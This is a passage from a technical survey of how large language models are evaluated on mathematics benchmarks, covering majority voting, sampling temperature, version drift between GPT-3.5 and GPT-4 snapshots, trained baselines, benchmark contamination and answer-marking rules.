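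Answers can also be too scattered for a vote to work well. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It compared a greedy answer with a vote among five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. On GSM8K, voting changed 12.0% of Qwen's answers from wrong to right and 10.5% from right to wrong. For Gemma, the figures were 11.0% and 4.0%.

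Across both benchmarks, Qwen's five answers to a problem included 3.8 different ones on average, so two matching answers were often enough to win the vote. In roughly half of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer was among the five but lost the vote. A compressed version of Qwen scored lower on MATH-500 with voting than without it (9.5% against 12.5%), but this difference came from 8 answers corrected and 14 made wrong, and could easily be due to chance.

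### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without a vote

Li and colleagues' 2024 study gives the clearest comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put worked examples in every prompt and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Benchmark | One greedy answer | Vote | Answers in each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 75.83% | 85.69% | 40 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 87.70% | 89.29% | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MATH | 35.53% | 49.97% | 64 |
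| GPT-4 | MATH | 50.44% | 60.32% | 64 |

On MATH, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a vote over several answers scored almost the same as GPT-4 with a single answer, although GPT-4 scored 10 to 15 points higher when both used the same method.

Voting raised GPT-4's score by almost 10 points on MATH but only a little on GSM8K, so the benefit depended on the problems as well as the model. On GSM8K, GPT-4's sampled answers to the same problem usually agreed, which left few errors that a vote could correct.

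Ten answers per problem were enough for most of the gain on GSM8K, with GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring 84.1% and GPT-4 89.2%. Voting over 40 answers with GPT-4 cost about $0.23 per problem, or roughly $300 for the whole test set. Li and colleagues put the cost of testing GPT-4 on all of MATH with 64 answers per problem at about $2,000.

To draw fewer answers, they sampled in groups of five on GSM8K and stopped as soon as all five in a group agreed. GPT-4 then needed an average of 8.0 answers per problem instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. On MATH, where they used groups of eight, it needed an average of 42.4 instead of 64 because its answers agreed less often. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used the model's confidence to decide when to stop. Over five benchmarks, this cut the average number of answers from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote.

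Some published GPT-4 scores come from using voting together with other aids. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023), GPT-4 reached 84.32% on MATH by running code, checking its own solutions and taking a weighted vote over 16 of them. Without the vote, it scored 73.54%.

Newer models have less to gain on these benchmarks. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98.0% with one answer to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this was not a simple count of votes. Loo considers the method increasingly wasteful, but it removed four fifths of the remaining errors, so drawing several answers may still be useful on harder problems.

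### Choosing a temperature for many draws

Temperature matters more for a vote than for a single answer. At temperature 0, the answers are almost identical, so a vote over 40 answers gives the same result as one answer but takes much more compute. Raising the temperature makes each answer less reliable, but the model is also less likely to repeat the same mistake in every answer.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with 15 open models on GSM8K and MATH, using temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. As the temperature rose, single answers tended to become less accurate, while very large votes tended to become more accurate and were often most accurate near a temperature of 1.0. The best temperature was lower with fewer draws, because a small vote may not identify the most probable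 of many competing answers.

The choice of temperature mattered more for some models than for others. With 40 draws on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 72.2% on average over the ten temperatures and 78.6% at the best one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 91.4% and 92.4%.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tested 13 open models on 200 MATH problems to find the best temperature for a vote among 128 answers. General-purpose models usually did best at about 0.5 to 0.7, while Du and colleagues recommend 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained specifically for the task. They sampled from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which helps keep the text readable at high temperatures. Without that limit, the best temperatures might be lower.

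They also developed a way to choose the temperature without knowing the right answers. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A program generates text at increasing temperatures and plots the logarithm of the average entropy. The curve flattens at first, then bends upwards as the text starts to break down. The program picks the temperature where this bend begins.

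On average, this method scored 0.3 points below the best temperature for each model. When every model used the same temperature, the average shortfall was 0.8 points at 0.7, 8.6 at 0.1 and 7.2 at 1.1. The method's advantage over a fixed 0.7 equals one problem out of 200, so avoiding extreme temperatures mattered much more than finding the exact best one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature during sampling. They drew five answers and compared the vote shares of the two most common ones. They lowered the temperature by 0.1 if the gap was small, to make the answers agree more, and raised it by 0.1 if the gap was large, to explore other solutions. They adjusted it again halfway through the draws.

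With 40 draws, this raised the models' scores, averaged over the ten starting temperatures, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. It helped much less when the starting temperature was already good, and the best score rose by more than half a point in only 3 of 30 comparisons. Neither study tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the best temperature for those models may differ.

### Single-draw, vote and any-of-k scores

Researchers can calculate three different scores from the same answers:

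- **Single-draw accuracy** is the average share of draws that are right. Papers often call it pass@1, but some use that name for the accuracy of one greedy answer.
- **Vote accuracy** is the share of problems for which the most frequent answer is right. Papers often write it as maj@k, where k is the number of draws.
- **Any-of-k accuracy**, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k draws is right.

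If each draw is right with probability p, the chance that all k draws are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares the three scores for the problem with two possible answers and five draws.

| Single draw | Vote of five | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

In the second row, drawing more answers lowers the vote's score but greatly raises the any-of-five score. Even a model that guessed between the two answers would get an any-of-five score of 97%. The any-of-five score is useful when something can check the answers, such as a program that tests computer code.

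To estimate any-of-k accuracy, researchers often draw more than k answers. Du and colleagues give the standard formula, which is 1 minus the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain only wrong answers. If 4 of 10 draws are right, 6 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 246/252, or 97.6%.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, includes a table that can mislead because it compares scores obtained by different methods. It lists GSM8K scores of 94.4% for Gemini Ultra and 92.0% for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score comes from a vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's is OpenAI's published result, with five worked examples and no mention of a vote. The table labels the two methods, but Google writes in the text that GPT-4 used "the same prompting technique". The table has no single-answer GSM8K score for Gemini Ultra, so it does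 not show how much of the 2.4-point lead came from voting.

The same report gives scores with and without voting for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% with a vote over 32 answers and 59.4% with one answer. The version of GPT-4 that can read images scored 56.8% with one answer. Google reported a lead of more than 5 points, but the lead was 2.6 points with one answer from each model.

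On MMLU, the method changed which model scored higher. With five examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. Google also had each model draw 32 answers, each with a chain of thought. It used the most frequent answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise a greedy answer without working. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% this way and GPT-4 87.3%.

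## Changes between versions of the same model

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested both versions of each model with the same prompt and settings in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), so the differences came from OpenAI's updates to the models. A lower score can mean that a model responds differently to the same prompt, although many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

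### How further training changes a model

A chat model first learns to predict text in pre-training, which takes months and gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters with much less data, such as human ratings of replies, so that the model holds a conversation and refuses some requests. Developers can afford to repeat fine-tuning regularly, and the updated model can keep its name.

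In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They expect capability to stay much the same between updates, while behaviour can change a lot.

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems when it writes out its steps and 50% when it answers directly. At first it always writes out its steps, but after an update that favours short replies, it does so for only a quarter of the problems. Its score falls from 90% to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, although it still solves 90% of the problems when it writes out its steps.

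GPT-4's scores before and after training on human feedback fit this view. Its SAT mathematics score fell and its AMC 12 score rose, but each changed by only three questions. The table shows the results for all six mathematics tests in OpenAI's comparison, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages. The GRE is a US test for admission to graduate school, and the AP exams are for advanced school courses.

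| Test | Questions | Correct before feedback training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 24 | 25 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 233 | 142 | 142 |

The totals are identical, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the feedback training did not substantially change GPT-4's abilities. But the prompts contained worked explanations, which led both models to write out their reasoning, so the comparison could not show whether the training had changed how GPT-4 responded to a question without such explanations.

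### Primes and happy numbers

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of both models on eight tasks, at temperature 0.1. Two of the tasks were mathematical. In the first, the models had to say whether a number was prime. The revised test has 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, with the composites drawn at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000.

The second task was to count the happy numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The 500 questions used intervals of size 6 to 10.

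The main prompts asked the models to think step by step. The researchers also asked the same questions without this request.

| Version | Primes, steps not requested | Primes, steps requested | Happy numbers, steps not requested | Happy numbers, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
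| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

On primes, asking for steps raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points in March and by 0.1 points in June. On happy numbers, the gain shrank from 56.6 points to 3.2. (The paper's text gives different gains for two of the results on primes, but they do not match the accuracies in its own table.)

By June, GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 on primes and from 2,164 to 10 on happy numbers, only enough for the answer. Its June scores were therefore closer to the March version's scores on prompts that did not ask for steps.

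These low scores are also close to what a model could get by always giving the same answer. In June, GPT-4 classified 987 of the 1,000 numbers as composite, getting 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes. On happy numbers, its most common answer was that the interval contained exactly one. About one number in seven is happy, so if happy numbers were spread at random, always answering "one" would be right about 38% of the time. The March version's 83.6% is too high to be explained by a fixed guess.

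GPT-3.5's improvement on primes came at least partly from a change in the order of its replies. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, while in June it reasoned first and then answered. For 17,077, the March version's reasoning correctly concluded that the number was prime, but its initial "No" was counted as the answer. Tam and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in JSON.

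Some of the other tasks show that a change in format can look like a change in ability. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had added quotation marks around its code to format it for display, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

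A format problem also contributed to a rise in GPT-4's score on questions that required searching Wikipedia, from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March, GPT-4 found the right answer to at least one question but did not write it in the form that the search program expected.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the share of correct replies fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the answer. The decline was not general, since GPT-4's success rate on three other simple formatting instructions changed by only −2, +4 and −1 percentage points.

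### The dispute over the prime numbers

The first version of the paper tested the models only on primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model could get full marks by calling every number prime. They tested the same four model versions on 500 composites. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the updates had only changed which answer they guessed.

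Chen and colleagues then added their own 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 points. The March version got 840 of the 1,000 numbers right. Even if it recognized all 500 primes, it must have got at least 340 of the 500 composites right, or 68%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that this version almost always got composites wrong.

The two groups used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not find the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew composites from the whole range of 1,000 to 20,000, and most of these were much easier. Of the 16,907 composites in that range, 11,401 (67%) are even or end in 5, and only 906 (about 5%) have no factor below 30.

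Suppose a model classifies numbers by their last digit alone, labeling a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise. On the revised test, it would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, for an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with GPT-4's actual score of 84.0% in March. It would get none of the critics' composites right.

This simple rule could produce both results. Some of GPT-4's March replies suggest that it worked this way, though the close match does not prove it. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as divisible by 5. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323. It made the same mistake when dividing by 11 and called 4,323 prime.

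Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that GPT-4 only pretended to check for factors. In one reply about 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to try, then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any divisions. In other replies, however, it did at least some of the work, writing out a quotient for each prime with occasional errors.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the test should measure usefulness or ability. For someone who used this prompt to sort ordinary numbers, GPT-4 had become much less useful. But the test does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because a different prompt might have made the June version write out its steps again. The happy-number results are better evidence that the March version had a real skill, since they do not depend on a choice between two answers, but they do not show whether the June version still had it.

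### The same updates on GSM8K and MATH

Worked examples can lead a model to write out its steps even when asking for them does not. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the dated snapshots with eight worked examples for GSM8K and four for MATH. It also used MGSM, which contains GSM8K problems in ten other languages.

| Snapshot | GSM8K | MATH | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 78.2% | 33.4% | 53.5% |
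| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 76.3% | 20.4% | 53.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 73.8% | 20.9% | 54.3% |
| gpt-4-0314 | 92.1% | 38.6% | 82.2% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 92.1% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 89.8% | 25.3% | 56.1% |

GPT-4's March and June snapshots were equally accurate on GSM8K, so the June version could still solve school word problems step by step. The update that improved GPT-3.5's results on primes and happy numbers also lowered its MATH score by 13 points. An update's effect on one kind of mathematics problem therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

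The drops in MATH and MGSM scores are harder to explain. Between March and June, GPT-4 lost 13.5 points on the translated problems and none on the English ones, so worse arithmetic was probably not the cause. The November preview scored 10 points lower on MATH than the June snapshot but 18 points higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Zheng and colleagues let the models answer in free form and used a program to extract the final answers, so a new snapshot that wrote its answers differently could lose marks for correct solutions.

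The rest of the test set-up can matter as much as the version. Li and colleagues measured 50.4% for GPT-4 on MATH with a single greedy answer, which is higher than the score of any GPT-4 snapshot in the table.

Researchers who used an undated model name could move to a new version without noticing. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K every month at the default temperature of 1. Accuracy was between 77.7% and 78.1% from March to June 2023, then fell to between 73.4% and 74.3% from July to September, a much larger change than the variation within either period.

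In a separate test that helps to date the change, Tu and colleagues sent the model the same 1,000 general questions three times a day and measured how much its replies overlapped with reference answers. The overlap changed abruptly around 28 June, probably because OpenAI had switched the undated name from the March snapshot to the June one. Zheng and colleagues also found a lower GSM8K score for the June snapshot, though by only 1.9 points. Two papers that tested "gpt-3.5-turbo" with the same prompt, one in May and the other in August, could therefore report scores about 4 points apart.

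A model's name can also stay the same when the chat application gains a new tool. *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 64 out of 120 on a Finnish school-leaving exam in August 2023 and much higher in November, when it could write and run Python programs. The two tests used different exam papers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

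*Large Language Models' Understanding of Math* (2023) describes two theorems that GPT-4 could not prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in June 2023. In October, GPT-4 gave a partial proof of one and a correct proof of the other. Two theorems are too few to tell whether a model update or chance caused the improvement.

### Similar averages, different answers

An update can change many answers while barely changing the average score. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested the 9 and 30 January 2023 versions of ChatGPT on 709 mathematics prompts, ranging from MATH problems to graduate-level proofs. The researchers rated each reply from 1 to 5 by hand. The 30 January version included OpenAI's announced improvement to ChatGPT's mathematics.

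The average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.29. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.25, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Each version had about the same number of replies rated 4, but fewer than half of those replies were to the same prompts.

GPT-4 was a much clearer improvement. It averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts, which Frieder and colleagues chose so that ChatGPT's ratings had the same average and spread as on the full set. GPT-4 received a perfect rating on 70% of the MATH problems, compared with 29% for the first ChatGPT version. GPT-4's percentage is less precise because the subset contains only 40 MATH problems.

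Some answers would have changed without an update, because the models' output is partly random. Chen and colleagues measured this in a survey of opinion questions. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so most of the changes came from the update.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of five open-weight models on GSM8K and MATH, using greedy decoding. The table shows the change in accuracy and, of the problems the old version got right, the share the new version got wrong.

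| Update | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K answers lost | MATH accuracy | MATH answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | +9.2 points | 4.2% | +19.6 points | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | +3.1 points | 2.6% | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | +4.8 points | 8.1% | +23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | +12.7 points | 23.6% | +1.8 points | 55.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B to Gemma 2 9B | +35.6 points | 4.9% | +32.0 points | 17.7% |

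Every update raised accuracy on both benchmarks but also introduced new errors. The older Mistral model solved 449 of the MATH problems in the comparison, and the newer one got 248 of those wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly because the newer model solved more than 248 problems that the older one had missed.

In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total of $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the total for 5 + 8 = 13 classes instead of 5 × 5 + 8 = 33.

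The updates may not have caused all of these changes. Small changes to a prompt also alter which problems a model solves, as Cheng and colleagues found when they added worked examples for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that can barely solve a problem may fail it after almost any change. This may be why the Mistral model, which solved few MATH problems before the update, failed so many of them afterwards.

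Recent studies of commercial models found similar changes on other tasks. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both in October 2025 and seven weeks later, after an update. But three of its answers had changed from correct to wrong, and three from wrong to correct. With only 12 tasks, chance could explain much of this.

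The prompt can also affect how many questions a newer model gets wrong that an older one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Of the judgements that GPT-4o mini got right, GPT-5 mini got 28.0% wrong with one prompt and 11.5% wrong with another.

### Repeating a result after a model has gone

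Narayanan and Kapoor could check the first version of the paper because OpenAI still offered both GPT-4 snapshots. They criticized OpenAI for keeping snapshots for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. OpenAI ended up offering both snapshots until 2026, but most researchers can no longer run them.

Researchers can still re-examine the replies that Chen and colleagues published with their prompts. For example, they could mark GPT-3.5's final answers instead of its first ones. They could also test the explanation based on the last digit by counting how many of the composites that GPT-4 recognized in March were even or ended in 5.

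Researchers would need new replies from the June version of GPT-4 to find out whether it could still recognize primes when it wrote out its steps, because saved replies cannot show how a model would have responded to a different prompt. Testing a newer OpenAI model would not answer this question, since a high score could just mean that the newer model is better.

Outside researchers could never fully repeat some of OpenAI's results. The company ran its exams on GPT-4 snapshots from 16 December 2022, 23 February 2023 and 1 March 2023, all older than gpt-4-0314, the first dated snapshot it offered to developers. The GSM8K score it reported for GPT-4 came from the base model, not the chat model.

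Models with downloadable weights are easier to retest, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. In 2026, Sheng and Lu could still test a Mistral model from December 2023. To repeat a published score, researchers also need the original prompt, settings and scoring program.

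## Comparing prompted models with models trained for the task

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, on two tests that used the same kind of prompt. Math-Shepherd solved 82.6% of the GSM8K test problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0%. On newly written problems of the same kind, Math-Shepherd's lead fell from 6.6 percentage points to 0.4, with scores of 75.4% and 75.0%.

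Researchers use models trained for a task as baselines to judge whether a well-prompted general model can replace them. The result depends on the prompt, the number of answers sampled, each model's training data and how the grading program marks the answers.

### Kinds of trained baseline

The oldest kind of trained model turns a problem into equations and leaves the calculation to ordinary software. In one DRAW-1K problem, a whole number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. DRAW-1K supplies a template for each problem, and the one here is m − n = a − b and c × m − n = 0. The model has to pick this template and fill in a = 6, b = 20 and c = 3. The software then solves m − n = −14 and 3m − n = 0, which gives 7 and 21. This method avoids algebra mistakes like the one ChatGPT made on this problem, but it fails if the model picks the wrong template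 or puts a number in the wrong place.

*Solving Math Word Problems via Cooperative Reasoning induced Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the best earlier scores of trained solvers on four collections of simple word problems. These scores range from 60.5% on MultiArith to 80.1% on SingleOp, whose problems need only one operation. By 2022, text-davinci-002 had scored 91.7% on MultiArith with eight worked examples in the prompt.

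A second kind of baseline is a language model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training adjusts the parameters to make each token of the written solution more likely, given the problem and the tokens before it. In symbols, it lowers the loss

L = −[log p(x₁ | problem) + log p(x₂ | problem, x₁) + …],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the solution. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01.

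In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model that reached 20.6% accuracy on GSM8K. *MetaMath* (2023) reports 41.6% for plain fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own model of the same size reached 66.5% after training on a larger set of problems and solutions, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated from the original training problems. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions scored 72.3% and 82.3%.

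*MetaMath* reports that its model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, but the result depends on the prompt given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In tests by Zhang, Joe-Wong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73.6% with a short instruction and 82.9% with the harder worked examples. The largest MetaMath model was well ahead of the first score and about level with the second. The models were also not independent, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced training data for MetaMath.

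In the third kind of baseline, a second model ranks the answers. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to score them. They trained the verifier on generated solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose among them. Zhu and colleagues give this system's accuracy as 57.0%.

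Their own system reached 63.2% with much smaller models and 40 solutions per problem. One verifier scored individual steps as the model wrote, which steered the search towards promising solutions, and another scored each complete solution. The system chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the scores. The researchers ran every experiment three times and reported the best result, so the published figures are somewhat higher than a typical run would give.

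Zhu and colleagues also tested the system on other collections, which helps separate the effect of ranking answers from the effect of sampling many of them. On MultiArith, the solution writer alone scored 77.3%, a plain majority vote raised this to 92.3%, and the full system reached 97.5%. On SingleOp, the corresponding scores were 53.2%, 59.6% and 85.2%. Voting therefore produced most of the gain on MultiArith, while the verifiers produced most of the gain on SingleOp. Zhu and colleagues call these results "zero-shot" because they had not trained the system on either collection, but they had trained it on GSM8K, so it had seen thousands of solved word problems.

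### Four GSM8K scores in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4's score on GSM8K with those of GPT-3.5, Google's Minerva (the best outside model that used a few-shot prompt) and the best system trained for the task. The table shows the conditions OpenAI gives for each score.

| Model | Accuracy | Examples in prompt | Written steps | Ranking of several answers | GSM8K training problems |
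|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 5 | Yes | None mentioned | Part of the set |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 5 | Not stated | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 8 | Not stated | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Chinchilla, trained version | 87.3% | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

The label for the Chinchilla system, "SFT+ORM-RL, ORM reranking", describes three stages. Its developers fine-tuned Chinchilla on solutions (SFT), then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), using rewards from a second model that judges final answers (ORM). At test time, a model of the same kind ranked several answers to each problem, though OpenAI does not state how many.

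GPT-4 scored 4.7 points higher than this Chinchilla system, which was helped by ranking. But GPT-4 was a newer model and had also trained on some of the same problems, so its lead does not show that prompting beats training.

PaLM had already reached 74.4% with a vote over 40 answers, so 58.8% was not the highest few-shot score of the time either. OpenAI seems to have excluded scores that used voting when it chose the best few-shot model, although it accepted a score that used ranking for the trained system.

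The GPT-3.5 score is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI used a standard ChatGPT snapshot for GPT-3.5's exams, but it does not name the version that scored 57.1%. It also does not state whether the five examples included written steps, or whether GPT-3.5 had trained on GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 seems to have written out its steps. The earlier text-davinci-002 scored 46.9% with written steps and 15.6% without them, so 57.1% would be a surprisingly large improvement if GPT-3.5 had answered directly.

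Zhang, Da and colleagues later gave both models five worked examples from the GSM8K training set and measured 76.0% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 91.1% for GPT-4. The gap was 15 points when both models had the same kind of prompt, less than half of the 35 points in OpenAI's report. Some of the reduction may come from a newer version of GPT-3.5.

### GPT-4's training on GSM8K and MATH

OpenAI describes the GSM8K and MATH problems that it added to GPT-4's training data as "a tiny fraction" of the total, but that fraction could still include many of the problems. A GSM8K problem has about 77 tokens, and a solution might add another 100. The whole training set of 7,473 problems would then come to about 1.3 million tokens. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so OpenAI could have included the whole set several times and still called it a tiny fraction.

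OpenAI held back some of the problems from training but does not state how many, so outside researchers cannot tell whether GPT-4 trained on a particular problem.

OpenAI places GPT-4's GSM8K score between "true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning", but it published no result for a GPT-4 trained without GSM8K problems, so how much they helped is unknown. The same caution applies to GPT-4's score on MATH.

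In experiments by Zhang, Joe-Wong and colleagues, GPT-4 with the short "math solver" instruction solved 84.3% of the GSM8K training problems and 83.2% of the test problems. The gap would probably be larger if GPT-4 had memorized many training answers. But the training problems could also have taught GPT-4 how to approach school word problems in general, which this comparison could not detect because both scores would rise equally.

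OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each test problem, ignoring spaces and symbols. It counted a problem as contaminated if any of the strings matched.

### How marking rules change a ranking

When ChatGPT was allowed to show its work, it gave completely right answers to 513 of the 1,000 DRAW-1K problems and partly right answers to another 287. Shakarian and colleagues compare this with EPT, a trained equation solver with a reported accuracy of 59%. ChatGPT's score is 51% if only completely right answers count, 8 points below EPT's, and 80% if partly right answers count in full, 21 points above it.

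A marker could also give partial credit. If each partly right answer earns c points, ChatGPT gets 513 + 287c points out of 1,000, which is more than 590 when c is greater than 77/287, or about 0.27. With half credit, which a teacher might give, ChatGPT would score about 66% and rank first.

The 80% is too high for a direct comparison, because EPT's 59% does not count partly right answers. The 59% also comes from other researchers' tests. Shakarian and colleagues do not state which problems those tests covered, and a solver that learns from some of the 1,000 problems needs to be tested on the rest. The stricter 51% is more comparable to EPT's score, and it puts the trained solver ahead of the February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

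A trained model can also lose marks because it writes its answers in its own style. The clearest case is DeepSeekMath-7B, a model trained for mathematics, which Zhang, Da and colleagues tested with two prompts. The standard prompt contained five examples from GSM8K in the benchmark's format. The alternative contained Wei and colleagues' eight examples from 2022, which use a different answer format. The scoring program marked correct numbers as wrong if the answer was in an unexpected format.

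| Model | GSM8K, standard prompt | GSM8K, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 18.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.2% |

DeepSeekMath was 57 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo with one prompt and 2 points ahead with the other. The prompts used different examples as well as different answer formats, so marking may not explain the whole change. But a model that solves three quarters of the problems with one set of examples is unlikely to lose most of that ability with another.

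A more lenient rule can lead to the opposite error. *CMATH* (Wei, Luan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,700 word problems from Chinese primary school workbooks and exams. Its program extracted every number that was likely to be the final answer and accepted the response if any was right. This avoids the errors of always taking the last number, but it could accept a response that mentions the right number and then gives a different final answer.

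The researchers checked 200 responses by hand. Of the responses that the program accepted, 96% were right (its precision), and it accepted 98% of the right ones (its recall). The program's score equals the true accuracy times recall divided by precision, so a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 60% × 0.98 / 0.96 ≈ 61%. An error of one point hardly affects the comparison between GPT-4, which passed the 60% mark in all six grades, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which passed it only in the first four. It could affect whether a model close to 60% passes. The error could also be larger for a model that lists many numbers, because the hand check gives only an overall average.

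Grading answers by matching numbers can also hide faulty reasoning. In one CMATH problem with irrelevant details, kittens eat 5 fish from a plate of carp and belt fish. ChatGPT answered that they ate "5 carp", although they had eaten 2 carp and 3 belt fish. A program that checks only for the number 5 would mark this answer correct.

### New problems in the style of GSM8K

A high score on a public benchmark can come from skill, from contamination or from narrow fitting, where a model has adapted to one kind of problem and does worse on others. To tell these apart, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write a new set of problems called GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and could not use a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed.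 They began with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205, chosen so that their answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

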